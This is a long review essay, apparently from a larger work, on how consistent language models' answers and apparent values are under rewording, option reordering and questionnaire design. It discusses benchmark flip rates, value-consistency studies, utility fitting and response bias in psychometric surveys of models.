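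SimpleQA has no comparable second scoring, and models get far more of its questions wrong. GPT-4.1-mini answers 80% of them incorrectly, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1. It still looks steadier, because its mismatch rate is 6.9%, half that of GPT-4.1. Its wrong answers may be the same each time, or they may vary in ways that the label "incorrect" hides. Llama-3.1 8B has an even lower mismatch rate, 2.6%, because it declines to answer 96% of the questions.

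An experiment on a system that searches web pages before answering suggests that correctness labels can miss many changes in answers to factual questions. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) kept the model and questions fixed and enlarged the collection of pages the system could search. Across 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference answer and 34 began to match it, so accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, though some of these may have been correct, since the matching was strict and a long answer could fail it. In total, 235 answers changed, but the drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 12 matches.

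Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this problem, because researchers can compare which option the model picked. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Lunardi and colleagues, tests 34 models on six benchmarks, using the original wording and five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and nearly all of these questions got exactly two different answers. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark, but most models lost some accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 scored lower on the paraphrases.

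The average of 15% to 30% includes some models that are consistent for bad reasons. The six weakest models average 24% accuracy, and their scores are within one point of each other on every benchmark. Always picking the same option number would produce these scores, and a model that did so would never change its answer. More accurate models were less consistent among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but more consistent among larger ones (0.79).

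Lunardi and colleagues took each answer from the model's most probable next token (a word or word fragment), a method that misrepresents what some models would write. But they kept the template fixed, so a bias towards one option number would mostly make answers look more consistent and is unlikely to have created the inconsistency they found.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

Some answers change even when the wording of the question does not. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cautions that deterministic decoding does not fully prevent this for models that run on a company's servers. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, small numerical differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

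Ok and colleagues asked three recent OpenAI models MMLU questions twice in the same form and then with the options reordered. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers on a plain repeat and 1.6% after reordering. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna was the only model for which reordering changed clearly more answers than repeating did. In the experiment by Ning and Li, 21% of answers differed in meaning after the collection grew, but 11% differed when nothing had changed.

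Faghih and colleagues don't subtract a baseline of this kind from any of their measures. They may therefore attribute some changes in the OpenAI models' answers to wording when repeating the same prompt would also have produced them. This is less of a concern for the Qwen models, which they ran on their own machines and which had the highest figures. In either case, the baseline affects only the explanation for the inconsistency, because a model that gives different answers to an identical prompt is no more consistent than one whose answer changes when the prompt is paraphrased.

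Both kinds of change seem to concentrate on questions where the model is undecided. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues compared questions whose answer changed when the options were reordered with questions whose answer stayed the same. Those whose answer changed had the smaller gap in probability between the two leading options about 85% of the time. This held even among questions that a model got wrong under every order, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

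### Why both findings can hold

Hua and colleagues varied the template and measured average accuracy, while Faghih and colleagues varied the question's wording and tracked each question's label. A small number from one study therefore does not contradict a large number from the other.

The two studies can also be compared directly, because both gave SimpleQA to GPT-4.1-mini. In the first, 12% of the 50 questions that the students marked changed between right and wrong. In the second, the model was right under at least one wording on 22.5% of questions and under every wording on 8.4%, so about 14% changed between right and not right. Its average accuracy across the wordings was only half a point below its accuracy on the original. The 12% could easily be off by several points with so few questions, but the two studies roughly agree when the model, benchmark and statistic are the same.

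In mathematics, rewording the question does not always change results more than changing the templates and worked examples. The figures from rewording MATH-500 imply that GPT-4.1-mini changed between right and not right on 7% to 12% of questions, well below the 32% that the students found on MATH when the templates and worked examples changed.

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions for four models, three of which can read images of tissue samples. They detected no change in accuracy for any model, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Training can also lower a model's flip rate while leaving its accuracy nearly the same. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), extra training cut a model's flip rate on chest X-ray questions from 14.6% to 4.4%. Its accuracy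 went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 158 questions.

Gains and losses cancel only when they are about equally common, and sometimes they are not. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. A drop like this may occur because the new wordings are harder, because some of them changed the question, or because the models had seen the original questions in training.

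"Prompt sensitivity" can therefore refer to benchmark scores or to individual answers. Hua and colleagues are right that benchmark scores and rankings are fairly stable, but individual answers still depend on the prompt for a sizeable minority of questions, even when capable judges do the matching. Stable scores and rankings may be enough for deciding which model to buy. But an average over a thousand questions can't show that a model believes something in the sense used here, because that requires the model to keep giving the same answer to the same question.

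Averages can also hide inconsistency in research on how models make choices. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision prompts and found no reliable shift in the average behaviour of four models. That supports its conclusions about average rates, but many individual decisions could have changed in opposite directions without changing those averages.

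## The view that models hold consistent values

Questions about euthanasia or gun control have no agreed correct answer, so researchers can only check whether a model's replies are consistent with each other. Two large studies did this and concluded that models have fairly steady values. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested whether a model takes the same side when a question is asked in a different form. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether thousands of a model's choices between pairs of outcomes fit a single ranking from worst to best.

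### The same side under four kinds of change

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions about topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, with five wordings of each question. The data set has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every rewording and translation. Before translation, it had 3,793 questions on 180 topics, or roughly 760 distinct questions. For each question, one answer counts as supporting the topic and the other as opposing it.

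They compared a model's answers across four kinds of change:

- paraphrases of one question
- different questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal
- a multiple-choice version and an open-ended version of one question
- translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese

Moore and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o and five open models with 34 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the results describe models that developers have since replaced. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability that each model assigned to each option letter. The comparisons of first-word probabilities with written answers showed that this method misrepresents some models, but the researchers checked that their models put most of their probability on the option letters.

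### How the inconsistency score works

Each wording yields a distribution over the labels, such as 80% supports and 20% opposes. To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the labels. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a whole set of wordings, Moore and colleagues find the centroid, the distribution with the smallest average divergence from all the answers. The score is the answers' average distance from that centroid, so a higher score means less consistency.

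Suppose a model is certain of "supports" under one wording and certain of "opposes" under another. The centroid of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½), and the midpoint between (1, 0) and the centroid is (¾, ¼). The first sum is ln(4/3) = 0.288, and the second is ½ ln(2/3) + ½ ln 2 = 0.144. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.216, and its square root is 0.46.

Moore and colleagues give 0.46 as the maximum for two labels. A complete flip scores well below 1 because the formula compares each answer with the average of the two answers rather than with the opposite answer. Their printed formula has no square root, but both 0.46 and their maximum of 0.56 for three labels match the formula with a square root added.

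The same arithmetic gives a feel for the scale.

| Pattern of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Certain support under every wording | 0 |
| 50% support under every wording | 0 |
| 60% support under one wording, 40% under another | 0.07 |
| Certain support under four wordings, certain opposition under a fifth | 0.27 |
| Certain support under half the wordings, certain opposition under the rest | 0.46 |

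A model with no preference gets the same perfect score as one with a firm view. A model whose preferred answer changes gets a low score if it was nearly undecided both times.

### Models compared with people

For comparison, the researchers put controversial US questions to 165 people recruited online. Of these, 84 answered several questions on one topic and 81 answered paraphrases. The large models were at least as consistent as the participants. Across related questions, Llama 3's average inconsistency score was 0.19 and the participants' was 0.29. A person who reverses one answer in five scores about 0.29.

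The comparison favours the models because people could only answer yes or no. An undecided person who says yes once and no once gets an inconsistency score of 0.46, while a model that moves from 60% to 40% yes scores 0.07. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overstate human inconsistency, and the gap shrank when they used entropy, which they calculated using only each model's top answer. Participants also worked quickly, taking a median of 2.5 minutes. The result is therefore good evidence that these models were not far less consistent than hurried survey respondents, but weak evidence that they were more consistent.

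Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones. The difference for GPT-4o was only about 17%. Among the controversial topics, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for consistency on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The human participants varied in a similar way.

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were generally more consistent than versions tuned to act as assistants, except that the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent on paraphrases. Across related questions, the base Llama 3 averaged 0.12, with topic scores from 0.07 to 0.20, while the tuned version's topic scores ranged from 0 to 0.45. A model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over both answers cannot score as very inconsistent on this measure, so these results do not show that base models have firmer values. The base model's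 narrow range is what one would expect from a model that seldom commits to either answer.

The models were also biased towards answering "yes". GPT-4 reworded each question under instructions to keep the meaning of "yes" the same, so a model that always said "yes" would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis using only questions on which "yes" means support, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the bias had little effect on consistency across related questions, since a strong bias would have made the restricted scores much better. The repeated analysis cannot show whether the bias inflated consistency across paraphrases, because "yes" keeps its meaning within each set of paraphrases with or without the restriction.

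### What supports and opposes leave out

Each answer was labelled "supports", "opposes" or, in some analyses, "neutral" before any of these calculations. For open-ended answers, a model wrote a paragraph of arguments, and Llama 3 labelled the paragraph by the side it favoured. Llama 3's labels agreed fairly well with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus (median kappa about 0.7).

Stance labels are a coarse way to judge whether two answers are the same. If a model would allow euthanasia only for dying adults when asked in English, but for anyone who asks for it when questioned in German, it would count as perfectly consistent because both answers support euthanasia. The label also leaves out reasons, so supporting euthanasia on grounds of personal freedom counts as the same answer as supporting it because of hospital costs. "Neutral" can cover a refusal, a balanced discussion and an admission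 of ignorance. When the researchers used only two labels, the judge had to assign even a balanced paragraph to one side.

Stance labels can also make compatible answers count as inconsistent. One of the five euthanasia questions asks whether people could misuse euthanasia if it were legal, and another asks whether legalising it could lead to a slippery slope. "Yes" to either counts as opposing euthanasia, though someone can support legalisation and still think people might misuse it. Some of Llama 3's high inconsistency score on euthanasia may therefore come from compatible views. This is less likely with the women's rights questions, because they ask about matters such as equal pay for equal work.

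If we accept the stance label as the test, the study shows that large models from 2024 usually stayed on the same side of a question when its wording, format or language changed. This is relevant to the concern that a chatbot will nudge millions of users in one direction, but it doesn't show which euthanasia law a model would recommend to a legislator, or whether it would recommend the same one twice. The models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values inferred from short and long answers.

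### Turning choices into a ranking

A model can consistently take the same side of each question even if its answers to different questions are unrelated. To look for a connection between answers, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them.

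The prompt was a forced choice between two outcomes, labeled A and B. It asked which outcome the model would prefer and told the model to reply with only the letter. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome $o$ an average utility $\mu_o$ and a variance $\sigma_o^2$. It treats each choice as if the language model drew a random utility for both outcomes and picked the higher one. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, divide the gap between their averages by the spread of that gap:

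$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the average utility is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and both variances are ½, then $z$ equals 1 and the predicted probability is 84%. Fitting means adjusting the averages and variances until the predictions come as close as possible to the observed choices.

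There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The researchers used 8,965 of them, about 7%, for fitting, and favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. They then tested the ranking on randomly chosen pairs that they had not used for fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the model chose the higher-ranked outcome more often.

Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a simulated model that answers A or B at random.

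| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers going to the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Choices predicted correctly on new pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The first figure for random answers is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. A cycle is a set of preferences that no ranking can represent, such as preferring a car to a kayak, a kayak to a horse and a horse to a car. The paper's text gives the rate of cycles as below 1% for the largest models, but its own figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.

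The 92% figure is strong evidence that GPT-4o's choices were related to one another. A ranking built from 7% of the pairs predicted most of the model's choices on the rest, which would be very unlikely if it had decided each pair for unrelated reasons.

Coherence also rose with capability. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. More capable models also made more decisive choices (a correlation of 0.87) and had fewer cycles (−0.79). Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of value systems as models grow. But weak models may also misread the outcomes or the instructions, and those mistakes would look like incoherent preferences, which could explain at least part of the trend.

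### Averaging over the order of the options

This method's results depend heavily on pooling the two orders. Suppose a model answers "A" all ten times in each order. It has picked each outcome ten times, so the pooled data show a 50–50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

They defend this reading with an example in which GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car. The letter seems to have mattered only when the two outcomes were close in value. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted rankings much more accurate on new pairs.

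The example is persuasive about GPT-4o, but the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence of indifference than Mazeika and colleagues suggest. If a model had a bias towards the letter A that sometimes outweighed a weak preference, averaging would cancel that bias and improve the fit just as well. In either case, a user who asks once gets a definite answer that would have been the opposite if the options had been swapped. The pooled preference describes the model's average behaviour over both orders.

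The rankings also stayed similar when the prompt changed. The researchers translated the questions from English into six languages, altered punctuation and spelling, reworded the request, replaced A and B with other labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities fitted under these conditions were highly correlated for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. As with benchmark rankings, a high correlation can still hide changes in individual choices, especially between outcomes of similar utility.

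Two further results suggest that the rankings do not come only from the A-or-B format. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with its highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained simple linear predictors on the internal activity of Llama models processing each outcome. The predictors' accuracy at predicting choices was close to chance for the 1-billion-parameter model, but close to that of the fitted ranking for larger models. The larger models therefore contain the information needed to rank the outcomes, although this alone does not show that they use it to decide.

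If the most common choice over 20 answers and both orders of the options counts as the model's preference, then GPT-4o has something close to a single ranking of very different outcomes, which can be used to predict new choices. That is a real result under the definition of a value used here. GPT-4o's fitted utilities also equate one Japanese life with roughly ten American lives, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly. Moore and colleagues would count such a denial as an inconsistency between two versions of one question, but the utility model leaves it out because it is fitted only to forced choices.

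### The same result in newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. For each model and kind of outcome, they set aside 5% of the pairs for testing and fitted a separate ranking of 136 to 168 outcomes. They again presented pairs in both orders, and counted a reply that was neither A nor B as half a vote for each outcome.

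The 28 rankings predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%. The finding from *Utility Engineering* therefore extends beyond GPT-4o and other models from that time.

Some of this accuracy comes from easy comparisons. The outcomes about religions, countries and animals also vary in how many are saved, and the fitted utilities rise almost perfectly with that number (a rank correlation of 0.9998). For all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes about religion each save 1,000 people, and the three lowest each save one. A model that always chose the larger number would make many of these choices predictably, without valuing one religion over another. The policy proposals include no such number, and accuracy on them was still 92.1%, so they are the more convincing part of the replication.

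Zhou and Ackerman fitted each kind of outcome separately, so the accuracy of their fits does not show that a single ranking covers lives, animals and policies. Mazeika and colleagues' mixed set of 500 outcomes is a harder test of this. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) raises a related concern that a model can order the statements on one scale correctly but not keep to that order when it compares them with statements from outside the scale.

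Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they had chosen. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after reading that the best entry would bring about a certain outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to make an effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The rankings predicted further choices between A and B very well, but the top-ranked outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of the models' writing.

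## The view that questionnaires create the appearance of values

Consistent answers can also come from the way researchers ask and score the questions. A model that tends to choose high numbers will look consistent on any set of questions where a high number always indicates more of the same trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue that most of the measured psychological differences between models arise this way. Their tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, but other researchers have found related problems in surveys of values.

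### The sameness rule inside a questionnaire

In a personality questionnaire, respondents rate how much they agree with short statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Among statements that measure neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, "I worry about things" is forward-worded because agreeing raises the score, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-worded because agreeing lowers it. Researchers flip the answers to reverse-worded statements, so that 2 becomes 4, and then average all the answers.

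This scoring treats agreeing with "I worry about things" and disagreeing with "I keep my cool" as the same answer, and agreeing with both as conflicting answers. Comparing the raw numbers would reverse both results. If a questionnaire has only forward-worded items, the two methods agree, and a model that answers 4 to everything looks perfectly consistent under both.

Early chatbots often contradicted themselves when a questionnaire item was reversed. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

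### Separating a trait from a bias

Meyer and colleagues describe the answer $x_{ij}$ of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. Response bias, $b_i$, is a tendency to pick one end of the scale or one labelled option regardless of the question's content. Reversing an item changes the direction of the trait's effect but does not change the bias.

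If $F$ is a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-worded items and $R$ the average raw answer to the reverse-worded ones, the two parts can be estimated as

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

The table applies this to four invented respondents on a five-point neuroticism scale, where the midpoint is 3.

| Respondent | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
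|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always answers 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Worrier with no bias | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Worrier who leans towards agreeing | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

On forward-worded items alone, the first respondent and the unbiased worrier look the same, and both appear to be consistent high scorers. Adding the reversed items gives the first respondent a trait estimate of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1. A researcher who used only the reversed items would flip this respondent's 4s to 2s and report a calm personality.

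The same method works for choices. If the riskier of two lotteries is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a respondent who likes risk will choose the riskier lottery under either letter, while one who favours the letter B will keep choosing B.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models tuned to follow instructions. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They presented each item in a fresh conversation, without random sampling, and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. They also used a set of questionnaires and gambling tasks about risk that 1,507 people had completed. They counted each trait or subscale as a separate instrument, for a total of 29, with five for personality and 24 for risk.

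For each personality trait, they correlated respondents' average agreement with the forward items and their average agreement with the reversed items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward items agree less with the reversed ones, so the correlation is negative. If respondents differ mainly in bias, the correlation is positive. Across the five traits, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

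If the trait and the bias are independent and there are enough items for noise to average out, a correlation of $\rho$ implies that bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation between respondents. This gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Leaving out the five models that gave the same number to every item lowers the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies a bias share of 78% to 87%.

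These percentages measure how much bias contributes to the differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers it explains. If all 56 models were equally and reliably calm, the trait would contribute nothing to the differences between them, and the bias share would be 100%. The models are unlikely to have shared a strong personality in this way, because most of the estimates for individual models lie near the midpoint of the trait scales.

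Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. A general habit of pleasing the user would be expected to bias them all in the same direction.

### Why biased answers look reliable

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, once answers to reverse-worded items are flipped. They usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items are strongly correlated.

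Bias can produce this pattern without any trait. Flipping an answer also flips the sign of its bias, so bias pulls a forward and a reversed item apart but pushes two forward items together. In a long questionnaire with a share $p$ of reversed items, the equation implies that the average covariance between items is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the trait and the bias across respondents. With no reversed items, bias counts in full. With a quarter reversed, it counts for a quarter as much, and with half reversed it drops out, so only a trait can keep the items together.

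On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers had an average correlation between items of 0.61 and an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one gambling task. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people, whose answers remained consistent on the balanced instruments.

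The 29 instruments come from only 13 questionnaires and tasks, so they are not independent tests, and the correlation of −0.95 is probably less certain than the published interval (−0.98 to −0.90) implies. But the relationship held under all ten ways of prompting the models, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Leaving out reversed items that contain a negation hardly changed the personality results, so the relationship wasn't due to trouble with the word "not". Reversing the whole answer scale did not help, because that changes every item in the same way. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, which nobody has yet tested.

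Paraphrase sets, like questionnaires without reversed items, can fail to expose a habit of saying "yes", and Moore and colleagues' paraphrases had this weakness.

### What more capable models change

Larger open models were only slightly less biased. Correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five personality traits, and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

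The bias averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones across the instruments that allow a comparison. Meyer and colleagues compare these figures with 0.09 for "the average human", but that exaggerates the difference. They averaged people's answers before computing the bias, which lets one person's habit of agreeing cancel another's habit of disagreeing. The comparison with the median person is fairer, and the best models look normal by that measure on two of the five traits.

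The headline percentages therefore mostly describe small and medium-sized open models. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Among the ten proprietary models, the correlations between forward and reverse averages were also positive but weaker, and ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

The trait accounts for the 10% to 19% of the variation between models that the bias does not explain, but "trait" in this equation includes any tendency that depends on what the items mean. A model that always gives the more flattering answer will deny worrying and claim to keep its cool, so its preference for flattering answers will be measured as calmness.

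Other work also finds that content matters. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Human ratings of the items' meaning explained 22% of the differences between items in how closely their answers followed this dimension, which would not happen if the dimension were only a liking for high numbers. Models high on the dimension agreed more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. So the questionnaires did measure something about the models, though not the 45 sets of traits they were designed to measure.

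### Surveys of cultural values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys can show which culture's values a model shares. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied only the format. The options ran in ascending or descending order, and the model replied with either a number or the text of an option.

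These changes often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The questions had four options, so adjacent options were 0.33 apart, and a format change that moves one answer in three by one option, all in the same direction, shifts the average by about 0.11. A shift this small is still enough to invalidate a claim that a model is closer to Germany than to Mexico.

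Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly by having models compare pairs of cover letters written to reflect opposite cultural values. Asking models for reasons before the rating had a large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) but almost none on their attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). The instability therefore depends on the topic. Asking for reasons is also arguably a bigger change than swapping the order of the options.

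In their best-known experiment, they revisited Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries, first on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, then on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for 100% of the pairs.

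This shows that the unequal values depend on leaving out a neutral answer. But "no preference" isn't necessarily the truer reply, since companies may well have trained their models to give it. GPT-4o's answers were orderly in both formats, so it can look strictly impartial or consistently partial depending on the options offered. Khan and colleagues say their work does not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid".

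Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a survey result is noise. They put ten questions from an international values survey to 12 models, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. Researchers use these questions to place countries on a two-dimensional cultural map. For each model $m$ and question $q$, Nguyen and Ahmad computed

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

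The first term in the numerator is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten repeats of one prompt, and the second is the standard deviation over 30 differently worded instructions. The denominator is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored (42%).

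That figure depends on adding the two kinds of noise, which gives a larger ratio than the usual method for independent errors, taking the square root of the summed squares. If both kinds equal 0.6 and the models differ by 1, adding gives 1.2 and the usual method gives 0.85. The ratio also applies to a single answer. Averaging over many prompts would remove much of the noise, but not the effect of a tone that a researcher uses throughout. Switching from neutral to friendly or combative instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

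A model's measured consistency can depend heavily on what counts as "the same answer", even when the answers are numbers. When asked to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number from its original one under 25 of 29 other instructions. By exact match, it was very inconsistent, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 points, so most of them were close together.

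The broadest finding still held, since all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed landed in the self-expression half of the map, as earlier studies of GPT models had found. These models are consistent if landing in the same half counts as the same result, but many are not if the result has to identify the nearest country.

### When the purpose of a question is obvious

Reversed items expose a model that ignores what the statements mean, but not one that works out what a questionnaire measures and answers accordingly. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to match the items of four well-known questionnaires to the traits or values they measure. The average F1 score, which combines how many matches were right with how many items the model found, was 0.94 out of 1. When asked to produce a particular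 score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

Han and colleagues call this contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the models' training data. The evidence that the models memorised the wording is weaker. When they had to reproduce items from the item numbers, their versions were on average no closer to the real items than a plain definition of the trait (a similarity of 0.31 against 0.32). GPT-5 did better, at 0.56. But a model can link "talkative" to extraversion from the meaning of the word, without remembering the test.

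Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether models answer questionnaires coherently because it is obvious what the items measure. They compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to various replies to real users' questions. Each reply had been linked to particular values or traits using human raters' own questionnaire profiles. The models identified the values and traits behind questionnaire items fairly well (average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the questionnaire), but could hardly identify those behind the realistic replies (0.09).

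The value that a questionnaire item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For personality, the trait measured explained 49%, compared with 9% by chance. For the realistic replies, the corresponding figure was no higher than chance. Value explained 8% of the variation in people's ratings of the same replies, compared with 2% by chance, so the replies did carry some information about values. But because value explained so little even in people's ratings, the lack of a pattern in models is weaker evidence than the contrast with 53% suggests.

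The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The variation explained fell from 49% to 24% for personality and from 53% to 43% for values, though the fall for values could be due to chance. After subtracting the chance levels, we can attribute roughly 60% of the coherence in personality answers, and a third of that in values answers, to obvious wording.

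If a model can tell that questions are about kindness, coherent answers are weak evidence that it values kindness, because it could produce them from knowledge of how a kind respondent would answer. The answers may still be sincere, since a person who recognises what the questions are about may also be kind.

One remedy is to have models choose between equally desirable statements, so that neither choice makes a better impression. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested this on nine models, using pairs of statements that measured different traits. Instructions to make a good impression distorted the scores much less than they did on ordinary rating scales, and the scores still largely matched the personalities that the researchers had assigned to the models.

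### Whether a biased instrument leaves room for values

A faulty questionnaire cannot show that a model has no values. Meyer and colleagues accept this and warn against concluding that models lack dispositions altogether. Many of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", suit models badly, and more suitable questions might reveal steadier differences.

The reply is right about values in general, but it doesn't show that models have the particular traits the questionnaires seemed to find. A model that agrees both that it worries and that it stays calm has described itself in conflicting ways, so under the definition of belief used here, it believes neither description.

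Unsuitable questions can't explain everything either. Okada and colleagues recovered assigned personalities, and *MindShift* (2025) reports that when prompts gave models a strong psychological leaning, scores on a clinical personality questionnaire moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. So questionnaires can detect a personality supplied by a prompt. Their failure to find clear differences between models without such a prompt is therefore some evidence that those differences are small, at least on the traits tested.

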